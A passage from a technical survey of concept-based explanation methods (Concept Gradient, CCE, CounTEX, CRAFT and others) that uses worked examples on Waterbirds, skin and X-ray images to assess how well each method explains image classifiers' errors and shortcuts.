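A single vector assumes that "more stripes" is the same direction everywhere in the space. Bai and colleagues drop this assumption. They learn a function $c(a)$ that estimates how much of the concept is present, and this function can be curved. To get it, they copy the original network and retrain the copy to predict concept labels, unfreezing one layer at a time from the end until the predictions stop improving. For one concept, their Concept Gradient is

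$$\text{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla_a c\cdot\nabla_a o_k}{\|\nabla_a c\|^2}.$$

The shortest small move that raises the concept score $c$ by an amount $t$ is $t\,\nabla_a c/\|\nabla_a c\|^2$. Along that move, the class score $o_k$ changes by $\nabla_a o_k \cdot \nabla_a c/\|\nabla_a c\|^2$ per unit of concept. To explain errors, we replace $o_k$ with the negative loss $-L$. If $c$ is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and this rate has the same sign as the derivative along a CAV.

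The denominator partly solves the problem of units. Doubling the background scale cut the derivative along a unit water vector from 1.245 to 0.622, whereas the error version of Concept Gradient with $c=\text{background}$ gives 1.245 on both scales. But for a concept that uses both activations, such as $c=\text{shape}+\text{background}$, it gives 0.934 on the old scale and 0.747 on the new one, because the shortest move that changes the concept by a given amount still depends on the norm.

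Bai and colleagues tested the method on a small network with two sine-shaped concepts whose true importance they knew. The method's mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for CAVs at their best layer. They then used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes, and counted how many of a bird's labelled attributes each method ranked among the 30 most important.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
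|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 97.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the advantage as only 6%, so its size is uncertain. A bigger problem for error attribution is that the benchmark rewards a method for naming attributes the bird has. In a false negative, the most important concept may well be absent or faint, and the benchmark would count naming it as a mistake.

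With several concepts, we also have to decide whether to treat them separately or jointly. Bai and colleagues consider an output $x_0+x_1$ with concepts $c_0=x_0$ and $c_1=x_0+0.1x_1$. The concepts get values of about 1.00 and 1.09 when treated separately, but $-9$ and $10$ when treated jointly, because raising $c_0$ while $c_1$ stays fixed requires lowering $x_1$ by ten times as much. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different changes. On the bird photographs, joint treatment reduced the 98.2% to 31.5%, barely above the 27% that a random ranking would get. An analyst who wants to know what happens when only one of several overlapping concepts changes still needs the joint version, even though its values can be extreme.

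RCAV, the method of *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), keeps the single vector but takes a finite step along it. For errors, the corresponding quantity is $L(a+sv)-L(a)$, where $s$ is the step length. For the waterbird on land, a step of 0.4 towards water corrects the answer, with a margin of 0.3, while a step of 0.4 towards shape leaves it wrong, with a margin of $-0.1$. The derivative alone does not show whether a step of a given length corrects the answer. The paper reports that RCAV is more accurate, more robust and faster than TCAV on its own benchmarks, but predicts that non-linear methods would do better with unlimited data.

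Some concepts have no single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If tigers are at $(1,1)$, zebras at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$, a linear head can tell all four apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Comparing the averages of the two groups doesn't help either, since both are $(0,0)$.

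Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a classifier that classifies a point by its closeness to the examples, so a concept's region can have several separate pieces. Given 200 examples with each concept and 200 without, it recognised concepts in new pictures more accurately than a linear classifier, especially in later layers. Their counterpart to the TCAV score, TCAR, is the fraction of a class's pictures that fall inside the concept's region. On the same bird dataset, TCAR had a correlation of 0.86 with the proportion of each class that people had labelled as having the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV.

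However, TCAR contains no derivative and doesn't use the head. If we set the bird classifier's weight for water to zero, the fraction of waterbirds in the "water" region stays the same, although the classifier now ignores water. The comparison with TCAV is also a little unfair. Crabbé and van der Schaar fault TCAV for associating American crows with yellow wings, but a positive derivative means that yellow wings would raise the crow score, which can be true even if crows don't have them. Regions are useful for checking whether misclassified waterbirds mostly lie outside "water", but one still needs the head to find out whether that mattered to the model.

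### Correlated concepts

The method labels a vector with whatever name the analyst gave the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled when it also separates pictures with and without some other concept. For example, a "striped" vector might also encode "red".

In Waterbirds, a direction meant to capture shape can also capture background. Suppose we compute a direction for waterbird shape from ordinary training pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Let shape average 2 for waterbirds and 0.5 for landbirds, and let background be 1 on water and 0 on land. Since 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background, the two average representations are $(2,\ 0.95)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.05)$, which differ by $(1.5,\ 0.9)$. When this difference is multiplied by the head's weights $(1,2)$, shape contributes 1.5 and water contributes 1.8, so about 55% of the score for "waterbird shape"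 comes from water. A classifier fitted to separate the two sets could rely on water even more, because the background varies so little within each set.

Rerunning the fit with other random samples doesn't help, because they would share the same correlation, so the score would be stable and pass the t-test. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of CAV scores, which absorb the contributions of correlated concepts. The remedy is to balance the examples, but the analyst can do this only if she already suspects that water matters. With equal numbers of both birds on both backgrounds, the difference in our example becomes $(1.5,\ 0)$.

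The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concepts led to explanations nobody could interpret, and that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. A vector may also represent "stripes on the left" instead of just stripes if every striped example has its stripes on the left and the layer retains information about position.

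### The direction that separates and the direction that varies

A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, but we want the direction in which the representation moves when the concept is added. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two directions can differ even when the examples are perfectly balanced.

We can put one of their two-dimensional cases into the bird classifier. Suppose that pictures with waterbird shape have average activations $(4, 3)$ and pictures without it have $(3, 3)$. Adding the concept moves the representation along $(1, 0)$, and the background is the same on average. Now let the pictures differ in sharpness, with sharper pictures raising both activations. Within each set, both activations then have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For normally distributed activations,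 the best separating direction is the inverse covariance matrix times the difference in averages:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction is 26.6 degrees away from the concept's own direction. Subtracting background raises the classifier's accuracy from 69.1% to 71.8%, because a high background value suggests a sharp picture, and some of the high shape value probably came from that sharpness.

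But now use $w$ to explain the waterbird on land. The head's weights are $(1, 2)$, and

$$(1,\ 2)\cdot(1,\ -0.5)=0 .$$

The error score for waterbird shape is zero, although the bird classifier uses shape and the concept's own direction gives 0.622. If the correlation is $\rho$ instead of 0.5, the product becomes $1-2\rho$, so the score is negative whenever $\rho$ is above 0.5. An analyst would then conclude that making this bird look less like a waterbird would reduce the error.

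Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference between the two averages, $\mu^+-\mu^-$, which in our example is $(1,0)$, the correct direction. Like the displacement between two pictures, this difference scales with the activations, so the derivative along it doesn't depend on their units unless you rescale the difference to length 1. In an unpenalised logistic classifier, by contrast, a weight shrinks when its activation's scale grows.

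To measure the effect in real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted known concepts into pictures and recorded how the activations moved. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, the difference in averages was closer to the true movement than the classifier's vector, although the classifier's vector separated the examples better. They also used both directions to train networks to stop using a timestamp as a shortcut, after adding it to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. In VGG16, the timestamp received 62% of a heatmap's relevance before the correction, 55% after a correction with the usual classifier vector and 26% after a correction with the difference in averages.

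The advantage was much smaller elsewhere, and it sometimes came with a loss of accuracy. In ResNet-18 the same share went from 30% to 29% with the classifier vector and 28% with the difference. Accuracy on pictures that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 59% with the classifier vector and 73% with the difference, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 82% and 76%. Pahde and colleagues still prefer a classifier for deciding whether a concept is present. For a derivative, the difference in averages is the better default, and newer methods such as *ConEx* (2026), which draws concept heatmaps, use it. However, it doesn't separate correlated concepts, since the vector that was 55% water was itself a difference in averages.

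### Instability across samples and layers

A CAV also varies by chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) identifies two sources of this variation, the choice of random pictures and the randomness in training the classifier. Computing the CAV as a difference in averages removes only the second.

Sampling error can substantially change the estimated direction. Suppose a layer has 512 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a set, and the concept shifts the average activation vector by a distance of 5. With $n$ pictures in each set, sampling error adds a random vector whose squared length is about $512\times 2/n$. For $n=30$ that is 34, more than the real shift's squared length of 25. The estimated direction would typically be about 50 degrees off, and two analysts with separate samples would get vectors with a cosine similarity of only about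 0.42. With 200 pictures in each set, the typical error falls to about 24 degrees and the similarity rises to about 0.83. With only 30 pictures of the concept, the error would still be about 40 degrees even with unlimited random pictures. Real activations are correlated, so actual errors may be larger or smaller.

*ICON decomposition* cites earlier findings that small changes to the concept examples can substantially shift importance scores. Refitting the vector on different halves of the concept set, not just against new random pictures, would reveal this instability.

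Changing the layer can also change the result, even with unlimited examples. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if, for every picture, adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at a later layer. To first order, a step $v_1$ at the earlier layer becomes $Jv_1$ at the later one, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives between the layers. Since $J$ usually varies between pictures, a single later vector can't match all of these steps, and they reject the hypothesis that CAVs are consistent.

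*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) measured the mismatch across a network's layers and found that it peaked at layers 5 and 6 before declining. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, one dataset gave usable results for individual images only at layers 6a and 6b, and null results at the others. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers. If the scores disagree, the analyst can't simply average them, because each describes a different intervention. The later layers can respond to water added early, but not to water added just before the head.

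## Which change in concepts would have corrected the mistake?

The error score $E_v$ covers an infinitely small change in one concept. With 170 concepts, an analyst gets 170 separate scores, but she can't tell from them which few changes would together have produced the right label. Abid and colleagues' method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), searches for that combination. A counterfactual explanation states how the output would have differed if something about the input had been different.

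An earlier version tried one concept at a time. Abid and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Explaining a Model's Mistakes*, moved the representation a fixed distance along each concept direction, reran the head and recorded how much the true class's probability changed. CCE instead gives every concept direction $c_i$ a weight $w_i$ and adjusts all the weights together:

$$\min_w\; L\Big(a+\sum_i w_i c_i\Big)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}.$$

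The network doesn't change. The first term is the loss of the shifted representation, computed with the true label. The $\alpha$ term adds the same penalty for each unit of weight on any concept, which drives most weights to exactly zero and keeps the explanation short. The $\beta$ term penalises the length of $w$, which tends to spread weight over similar concepts. The limits differ from picture to picture and are meant to stop the search from adding a concept the picture already has or removing one it lacks.

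The concept bank covers objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. Abid and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 170 concepts, generally on about 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without, and dropped the two concepts whose classifiers scored below 70% on held-out pictures.

In an example from Abid and colleagues, a network labels a zebra as an African crocodile with probability 0.78. The concept "field" scores 0.43 and "water" scores −0.79, which means that adding field to the representation or removing water from it would make "zebra" more probable. Abid and colleagues suggest that a user might respond by training on zebras from more varied environments. The scores describe how this model uses field and water, so they don't imply that zebras in water are intrinsically hard to recognise.

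### The first step is a gradient probe

Start the search at $w=0$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\nabla_a L\cdot c_i .$$

Both penalties have a kink at zero, where standard software takes their slope to be zero. A first gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$w_i=-\eta\,\nabla_a L\cdot c_i=\eta\,E_{c_i}(x),$$

which is the error score from the previous section times a constant. The representation moves by

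$$\Delta a=-\eta\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)\nabla_a L .$$

This is a gradient probe with $\sum_i c_ic_i^\top$ in place of $A^{-1}$, so choosing a concept bank amounts to choosing a norm. If the bank contains "water" twice under different names, the first step moves twice as far along water. The 168 concepts can span at most 168 of the 512 dimensions in ResNet-18's second-to-last layer. The search cannot use any part of the gradient outside that span, even if that part would have corrected the error with the smallest change.

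### When one step and the full search disagree

If the head is linear and only two classes matter, the gradient keeps the same direction. Without penalties or limits, the full search then changes the concepts in the same proportions as the gradient step, but by a larger amount. Any disagreement between the two must come from the penalties, the limits, additional classes or a nonlinear head.

The bird classifier shows what the first two do. Take the waterbird on land, at $(1.5,\ 0)$, and the waterbird in the reeds, at $(0,\ 0.75)$. Let the concepts be shape and water, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0$. Suppose the limits let the search raise shape to at most 2 and water to at most 1.

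| Method | Waterbird on land (shape, water) | Waterbird in reeds (shape, water) |
|---|---|---|
| First step, $\eta=1$ | 0.62, 1.24 | 0.62, 1.24 |
| Full search, penalty only | 0, 1.12 | 0, 1.12 |
| Full search, penalty and limits | 0, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.25 |

The penalty removes shape because water has twice the effect for the same penalty. But with the penalty alone, the search still adds water to a picture of a bird that is already on a pond. With the limits, it can add only a little water to that picture and has to make up the rest with shape. The limits thus let CCE distinguish two errors that have the same gradient, but they depend on the concept classifiers correctly detecting what is already in the picture.

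Abid and colleagues tested this by training a network on pictures of dogs with either water or a bed. When they tried concepts one at a time, the method recommended both, even for pictures that already had one of them. With the limits, the score of the concept already present dropped in the selected pictures they show.

A third class can cause a more serious disagreement. The dog in the earlier example has scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Suppose one unit of "fur" raises the dog and cat scores by 1 each, while one unit of "collar" raises only the dog score, by 0.6. The error scores are 0.69 for fur and 0.54 for collar, so the first step ranks fur higher. But adding fur alone can't correct the mistake, because it leaves the cat score 0.7 above the dog score, while adding a little over three units of collar would correct it.

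The penalty can select one of two correlated concepts and leave out the other, even when they have nearly the same effect on the loss. Suppose that "water" lowers the loss slightly faster than "blueness" per unit of weight. The first step gives them nearly equal weights, but a search with only the $\alpha$ penalty and a two-class linear head puts all the weight on "water" until that weight reaches its limit. A slightly different set of example pictures could reverse the order, and the search would then put all the weight on "blueness". The sparse explanation is easier to read than the list of derivatives, but it can be less stable.

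### Tests with planted shortcuts

Testing whether CCE names the right concept requires networks with known shortcuts. Abid and colleagues built 20 by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each network distinguished five animals, and in its training set of 750 images, one animal always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. Abid and colleagues then ran CCE on 50 misclassified images of that animal without the concept, and counted how often the concept was among CCE's top three.

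| Method | Companion in top three | Median rank, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Derivative along each concept | 0.003 | 76.5 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on a network without the shortcut | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| Full CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |

The gap between the last two rows comes almost entirely from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where the one-at-a-time version scored 0.36 and full CCE scored 0.98. Without that scenario, both averages are about 0.94. Of the 20 scenarios, full CCE did better in six and worse in seven. So these experiments give little reason to prefer the joint search for finding a single planted shortcut. Its benefit would have to come from the limits and from shorter explanations.

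The derivative scored 0.003, which is worse than guessing, but this doesn't rule out the gradient probe. These networks have a linear last layer, and Abid and colleagues normally place their concept directions just before it. With one main competing class and equal steps, the derivative and the finite step must then rank the concepts identically, so something else must explain most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.003. It could be unequal step lengths, several competing classes or the way the baseline was set up. The formula given for the derivative doesn't specify which class's probability to differentiate, and Abid and colleagues point out that the method was not designed to explain single pictures. The CoCoX result also needs some caution, because Abid and colleagues had to write their own version with several changes.

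The control shows that a concept can score highly without a planted shortcut. In most scenarios the control network never produced the companion, but it did for 66% of the bird pictures with "water" and 50% of the dog pictures with "horse". The pretrained features or the concept directions may already link those pairs.

Two further tests were closer to practice. In the first, only some of the training pictures had the companion, and CCE still found it in most scenarios when the share was at least about 20%. In the second, Abid and colleagues removed the companion from the bank, and CCE returned related concepts instead. For dogs with beds, the top five were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, from which one could easily guess "bed". For dogs with snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, and I doubt many people would guess "snow" from those.

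### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

The two medical applications have no planted answer to check the explanations against. For the first, Abid and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 114 skin conditions on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 images, but it reached only 20% accuracy. They added eight concepts, among them dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data had 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of dark skin. "Dark skin type" was among the three most negative concepts for 23 of 24 misclassified dark-skin test images. It is puzzling that there were 24 such test images, since a random split with 80% for training should have left about six.

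For other conditions, CCE suggested less blur, more zoom or less skin hair. A dermatologist judged these explanations plausible reasons why the images were hard to classify. But CCE also sometimes returned concepts such as "water" or "ashcan" for skin images, which the paper attributes to similarity between those concepts' directions and relevant textures. The paper leaves the user to discard them, which is easy for "ashcan" but much harder for an irrelevant concept that sounds medical.

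The second application used a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on frontal X-rays from one hospital. Its mean AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance, was 0.903 there and 0.779 at another hospital, which also took X-rays from the side. Abid and colleagues picked 150 misclassified side views, and "lateral view" received the most negative score in all 150. A cardiologist would expect this from a network trained only on frontal views.

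In both applications, the clinicians confirmed that the explanations made medical sense. But there is no comparison with correct answers. If "lateral view" also had the most negative score on side views that the network got right, the result of 150 out of 150 would be little evidence of why the network got these particular ones wrong.

### Defining concepts by text

CCE's scores can be unstable because its concept directions depend on which example pictures are used to fit them. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) twice drew 30 positive and 30 negative pictures per concept from CCE's own collection and fitted directions to each set. The two directions for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and the resulting CCE scores ranked the concepts very differently. CCE normally used more pictures, so its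 scores should be somewhat more stable than this.

Their alternative, CounTEX, takes concept directions from CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and matching captions close together in one space. The direction for stripes is the CLIP embedding of "A photo of striped object" minus that of "A photo of object", scaled to length 1. Adding a concept to the bank therefore only requires writing a phrase for it.

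The classifier has its own representation space, however, so CounTEX needs a small network $q$ to map the classifier's representation into CLIP's space and another, $r$, to map it back. With $t_i$ for the text directions, the shifted representation is

$$a'=r\Big(q(a)+\sum_i w_i t_i\Big).$$

Kim, Oh and colleagues trained both maps on ImageNet pictures, first to match the embeddings in each space and then also to make $r(q(a))$ close to $a$. The search stops as soon as the label changes, or after 100 steps. They state a learning rate of $10^{-10}$. If they used that rate, the weights would barely leave zero, and the ranking would mostly reflect the first gradient step.

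The maps can distort the explanation. Even with every $w_i$ at zero, $r(q(a))$ differs from $a$, so an analyst should check that the round trip alone doesn't change the label. For ResNet-18, the normalised squared error of the map back was 0.327, which corresponds to an error about 57% as long as the representation. The same measure between two different pictures of the same class was 0.713. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. One of their methods rebuilds a representation from its concepts, and for a VGG19 network this often changed the label before they had removed any concepts, so they dropped the method for that network.

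The map $r$ back from the CLIP embedding can also mix concepts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the embedding contained information about the background of our birds but not their shape. Then $r$ would have to estimate shape from background. With equal numbers of both birds, and 95% of each kind on its usual background, the average shape is 1.925 for pictures on water and 0.575 for pictures on land. So $r$ would add 1.35 units of shape with every unit of water, and 40% of the effect on the margin of an explanation containing only "more water" would come from shape.

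Text embeddings can also entangle concepts. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) note in *Hide and Seek* that models that embed text and pictures in a shared space can give "baldness" and "male" similar vectors, and that the two kinds of embedding occupy different regions of that space. Subtracting one text embedding from another removes a constant offset between the regions, but the remaining direction may not match how pictures vary. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) found "hammock" among the top concepts for a picture of the sea that showed no hammock.

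CounTEX nonetheless did better than CCE in the comparison by Kim, Oh and colleagues. For pairs of animal or bird classes, they measured how well each method ranked the target class's distinguishing attributes above the other class's. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and CCE between 0.58 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. This measure favors explanations that match how the classes differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences, so a correct explanation of a shortcut could score badly.

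They also tested a correction on an actual picture of a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled as a rhinoceros. CounTEX proposed more water and less field. When they replaced the background with water, the label changed to "hippopotamus". This was only one picture. The edit also added water and removed the field at once, so either change alone might have been enough.

*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler, 2024) applies the same scheme to chest X-rays, using a text–image model trained on radiographs and a bank of 192 medical phrases. It looks for the changes that would turn "No Finding" into one of three diagnoses, so it doesn't explain errors. When the diagnosis itself was added to the bank as a check, it ranked first in 98% to 100% of cases. The classifier in that check was built directly on the text–image model and needed no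 maps between spaces, so the result doesn't show whether the maps work.

They then compared the top concepts with features listed by radiologists in an earlier study. For an enlarged heart, the main feature was almost always among the top five. For fluid around the lungs, the top five contained only 43% to 50% of the main features, and the top ten contained 78% to 100%. Secondary features appeared less often, partly because they included "older patients", which can't really be added to an X-ray.

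### Several corrections for one error

Even with perfect concept directions, a correction need not identify the cause. For the waterbird on land, any change with

$$w_{\text{shape}}+2w_{\text{water}}>0.5$$

produces the right label. Slightly more than 0.5 of shape will do, or slightly more than 0.25 of water, or any number of mixtures. The penalty chooses among them, and its choice depends on the units, just as the direction of a gradient probe does.

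Real networks also have many alternatives. Canizales and colleagues searched for minimal sets of concepts whose removal changes a network's label. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. For trucks that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, they searched sets of one or two concepts and found an average of about 400 minimal sets per picture. The new label only has to differ from the old one, so some of these sets may not correct the error. Canizales and colleagues count which sets recur across many pictures with the same kind of mistake, which is more informative than picking one set for one picture.

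*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) also keeps several answers, selecting up to three explanations that differ from one another. The classifier it explains decides whether a picture is private, and the method removes concepts that another model found in that picture. In the paper's examples, CounTEX tended to repeat the same concepts for different pictures and to include things that weren't there. But because Baia and Cavallaro's method only removes what a picture contains, it cannot identify what a false negative was missing. The method of Tokas and colleagues, which hides a concept in the picture and records how the output changes, has the same limitation.

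Some newer methods generate an altered picture so that people can see the proposed change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch concepts on and off during generation. An earlier method, *CoLa-DCE* (2024), altered a picture of a brambling that a network had misclassified as a junco. The corrected version had an orange chest, different feathers and a grey-blue head, and the paper concludes that such comparisons make the root cause apparent. But these three features changed together, and the picture doesn't show which changes were needed to correct the classification.

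The planted shortcuts of Abid and colleagues give a rough idea of how often adding a concept might correct a mistake that its absence didn't cause. Their elephant network misclassified 18% of elephants with buildings and 28% of those without. If the two sets of pictures were otherwise alike, missing buildings would account for only about a third of the errors on elephants without buildings. Yet CCE put "building" in its top three concepts for every misclassified elephant. With 50 pictures in each set the estimate is very noisy, but it's quite possible that adding a building would have corrected many errors that had some other cause, such as a hidden trunk.

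An analyst can at least check whether a correction depends on a particular concept by fixing that concept's weight at zero and searching again. With the same limits as before, the waterbird on land can be corrected without shape but not without water, because shape can bring the margin only to exactly zero. The waterbird in the reeds can be corrected without water but not without shape.

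## Can a gradient probe find an unknown shortcut?

The methods described so far need someone to name the concepts first. If nobody puts "bamboo" in the concept bank, CCE can at best return a related concept. Vitry and colleagues instead extract unnamed concepts from the network's own activations and use its mistakes to decide which ones look like shortcuts. They need only a trained network and a held-out set of images with class labels, which they call the bias-audit set. An analyst doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but does have to look at the flagged concepts and work out what they are.

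### Building a concept bank from patches

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced the procedure that builds the bank. It runs separately for each class:

1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly.
2. Cut patches from them, resize each patch to the network's input size and record its activations.
3. Put the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per patch, and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

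$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^\top\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Since no entry can be negative, the factorisation has to describe every patch as a sum of parts, and one concept can't cancel another. To find out what a concept stands for, an analyst looks at the patches with the largest amounts of it.

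With $W$ fixed, any new representation $a$ gets its own list of concept amounts,

$$u(a)=\arg\min_{u\ge 0}\|a-uW^\top\|_2^2 ,$$

a calculation called non-negative least squares.

Fel and colleagues warn that a bank built only from correctly classified pictures may miss important biases and failures. In their opening example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a man on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts for this prediction are dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they shovel snow.

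They also tested whether such concepts help people understand a network. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures. On a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw none. On pictures of leaves, the figures were 86% and 75%. The third task, telling red foxes from kit foxes, was meant to represent complicated failures, and CRAFT's explanations lowered accuracy on it from 60% to 52%. None of the other methods helped noticeably on that task either. So these concepts seem useful for spotting one dominant bias, but there is much less reason to expect them to explain errors in general.

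The factorisation also has more than one solution. Suppose every patch in the bird classifier is a mixture of $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, where the first number is shape and the second is background. A bank with those two vectors reconstructs the patches exactly, but so does a bank with pure shape $(1, 0)$ and pure background $(0, 1)$. An analyst would much prefer the second bank, but both have the same reconstruction error.

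### Scoring concepts by what the probe switches on and off

Fel and colleagues rank concepts by how much a class score varies when they randomly scale each concept down. That ranking shows what the network uses, including good evidence. Vitry and colleagues want to separate shortcuts from good evidence, so they examine the classifier's errors.

For each misclassified picture, they decompose the representation into concepts, take one gradient probe step with the true label, set any negative activations to zero and decompose the result again. They treat a concept as active if its amount is above zero, however small it is. Write $I_k(a)$ for 1 if concept $k$ is active and 0 if it isn't. For one class, concept $k$ gets two averages,

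$$E^{\text{FN}}_k=\text{mean over false negatives of } I_k(a')-I_k(a),$$

$$E^{\text{FP}}_k=\text{mean over false positives of } I_k(a)-I_k(a'),$$

and the bias score is $S_k=\tfrac12(E^{\text{FN}}_k+E^{\text{FP}}_k)$. A concept scores 1 if the probe adds it to every false negative and removes it from every false positive.

The score relies on the earlier idea that a false negative probably has the defining features and lacks the shortcut. A false positive for "waterbird" is a landbird, which should lack those features, so something else probably led the network to "waterbird". Take pure shape and pure background as the two concepts:

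| Error | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land, $(1.5,\ 0)$ | active before and after | switched on |
| Landbird on water, $(0,\ 1.2)$ | inactive before and after | switched off |

Background scores 1 and shape scores 0. The probe also raises shape for the first bird, but the score doesn't count increases in a concept that is already active. The score can therefore single out background even though, with a linear head, the gradient has the same direction for every waterbird.

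The second row needs a fairly long step. With $d=0.5$, the probe only lowers the landbird's background from 1.2 to 0.6, which still counts as active. Switching the background off takes a $d$ slightly above 1.

The result also depends on the choice of bank. With the mixed bank of $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the waterbird on land starts with only $(3,1)$ active and ends a long probe with only $(1,1)$ active. The mostly-shape concept $(3,1)$ therefore counts as removed, although the probe increased shape, and the concept the analyst is led to suspect is half shape and half water.

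### Results on three datasets

Vitry and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting, using small three-layer networks for Colored MNIST, ResNet-18s for Waterbirds and ResNet-50s for CelebA. They took the audit pictures from each dataset's validation split. For Colored MNIST they extracted eight concepts per class from patches of size 6, and for the other two datasets they extracted ten per class from patches of size 50. They chose the Waterbirds settings by experiment and reused them for CelebA without tuning, so CelebA is the fairer test of how the method would do on a new problem.

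They first checked whether the bank contains the shortcut. For Waterbirds, they measured the share of background in each concept's most typical patches, and called a concept aligned with the bias if that share was at least 85%. They reliably found a concept dominated by background. For Colored MNIST, they compared each concept vector with an estimated colour direction. The best match had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.6 in networks that had learned the colour shortcut, but was weak in networks trained without it.

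Vitry and colleagues then checked whether the score identifies those concepts. Waterbirds concepts with scores above 0.55 had an average background share of more than 0.8, so they used 0.55 as the threshold everywhere. The baseline for this average is well above zero, because birds fill only part of a picture and even random patches would contain a lot of background. On Colored MNIST the scores were less clear-cut, and according to the appendix, concepts were consistently aligned with colour only from a score of about 0.7.

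A third check used the test pictures and their background or gender labels. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables agree, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. Vitry and colleagues calculated it between whether a concept was active and whether the picture had the shortcut attribute, ignored the sign, and averaged over the statistically significant pairs.

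| | Flagged concepts per network | Correlation, flagged | Correlation, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| Colored MNIST, biased audit set | 4.9 | 0.418 | 0.261 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased audit set | 5.7 | 0.399 | 0.156 |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with other colours | 2.7 | 0.479 | 0.140 |

On Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts are clearly more related to the shortcut than the other concepts. Statistical significance alone is not informative, because 79% of the other pairs on Waterbirds were also significant.

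The CelebA result is weak, and comparing it with hair colour alone makes it look weaker. The test split has 19,962 pictures. Vitry and colleagues give a ratio of blond to non-blond of 1 to 6.5, so about 2,660 of the pictures show blond people, and only 180 of those show men. Blond hair itself therefore has a correlation of about 0.26 with gender. A concept that detected only hair colour, as the classifier is supposed to, would correlate more strongly with gender than the average flagged concept does.

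Vitry and colleagues described each flagged concept by running its most typical patches through a separate classifier that can produce almost any label. For landbirds it returned "bamboo" and other plants, and for waterbirds "wave", "sea" and "gray whale". An analyst who had never heard of the Waterbirds shortcut could easily guess it from these labels. About half of the networks also had an autumn-leaves concept, whose typical patches included a bird's wing with leaf-like camouflage. On Colored MNIST, the name of the planted colour was among the top five labels for almost every class. The exception was the digit 9, whose colour was grey. The method flagged no concept for it in any run, perhaps because the networks treat grey as the default and barely encode it.

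### What a very long step measures

Vitry and colleagues used a step size of 20,000 in all of these experiments, and this step size changes what the score measures. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, assumes two classes, $y$ and $z$, and a linear head. They don't say that the head is linear, but a standard ResNet has a linear head.

Let $\Delta=v_y-v_z$ be the difference between the two classes' rows of head weights. From the formula for the loss gradient, the probe moves a false negative of $y$ to

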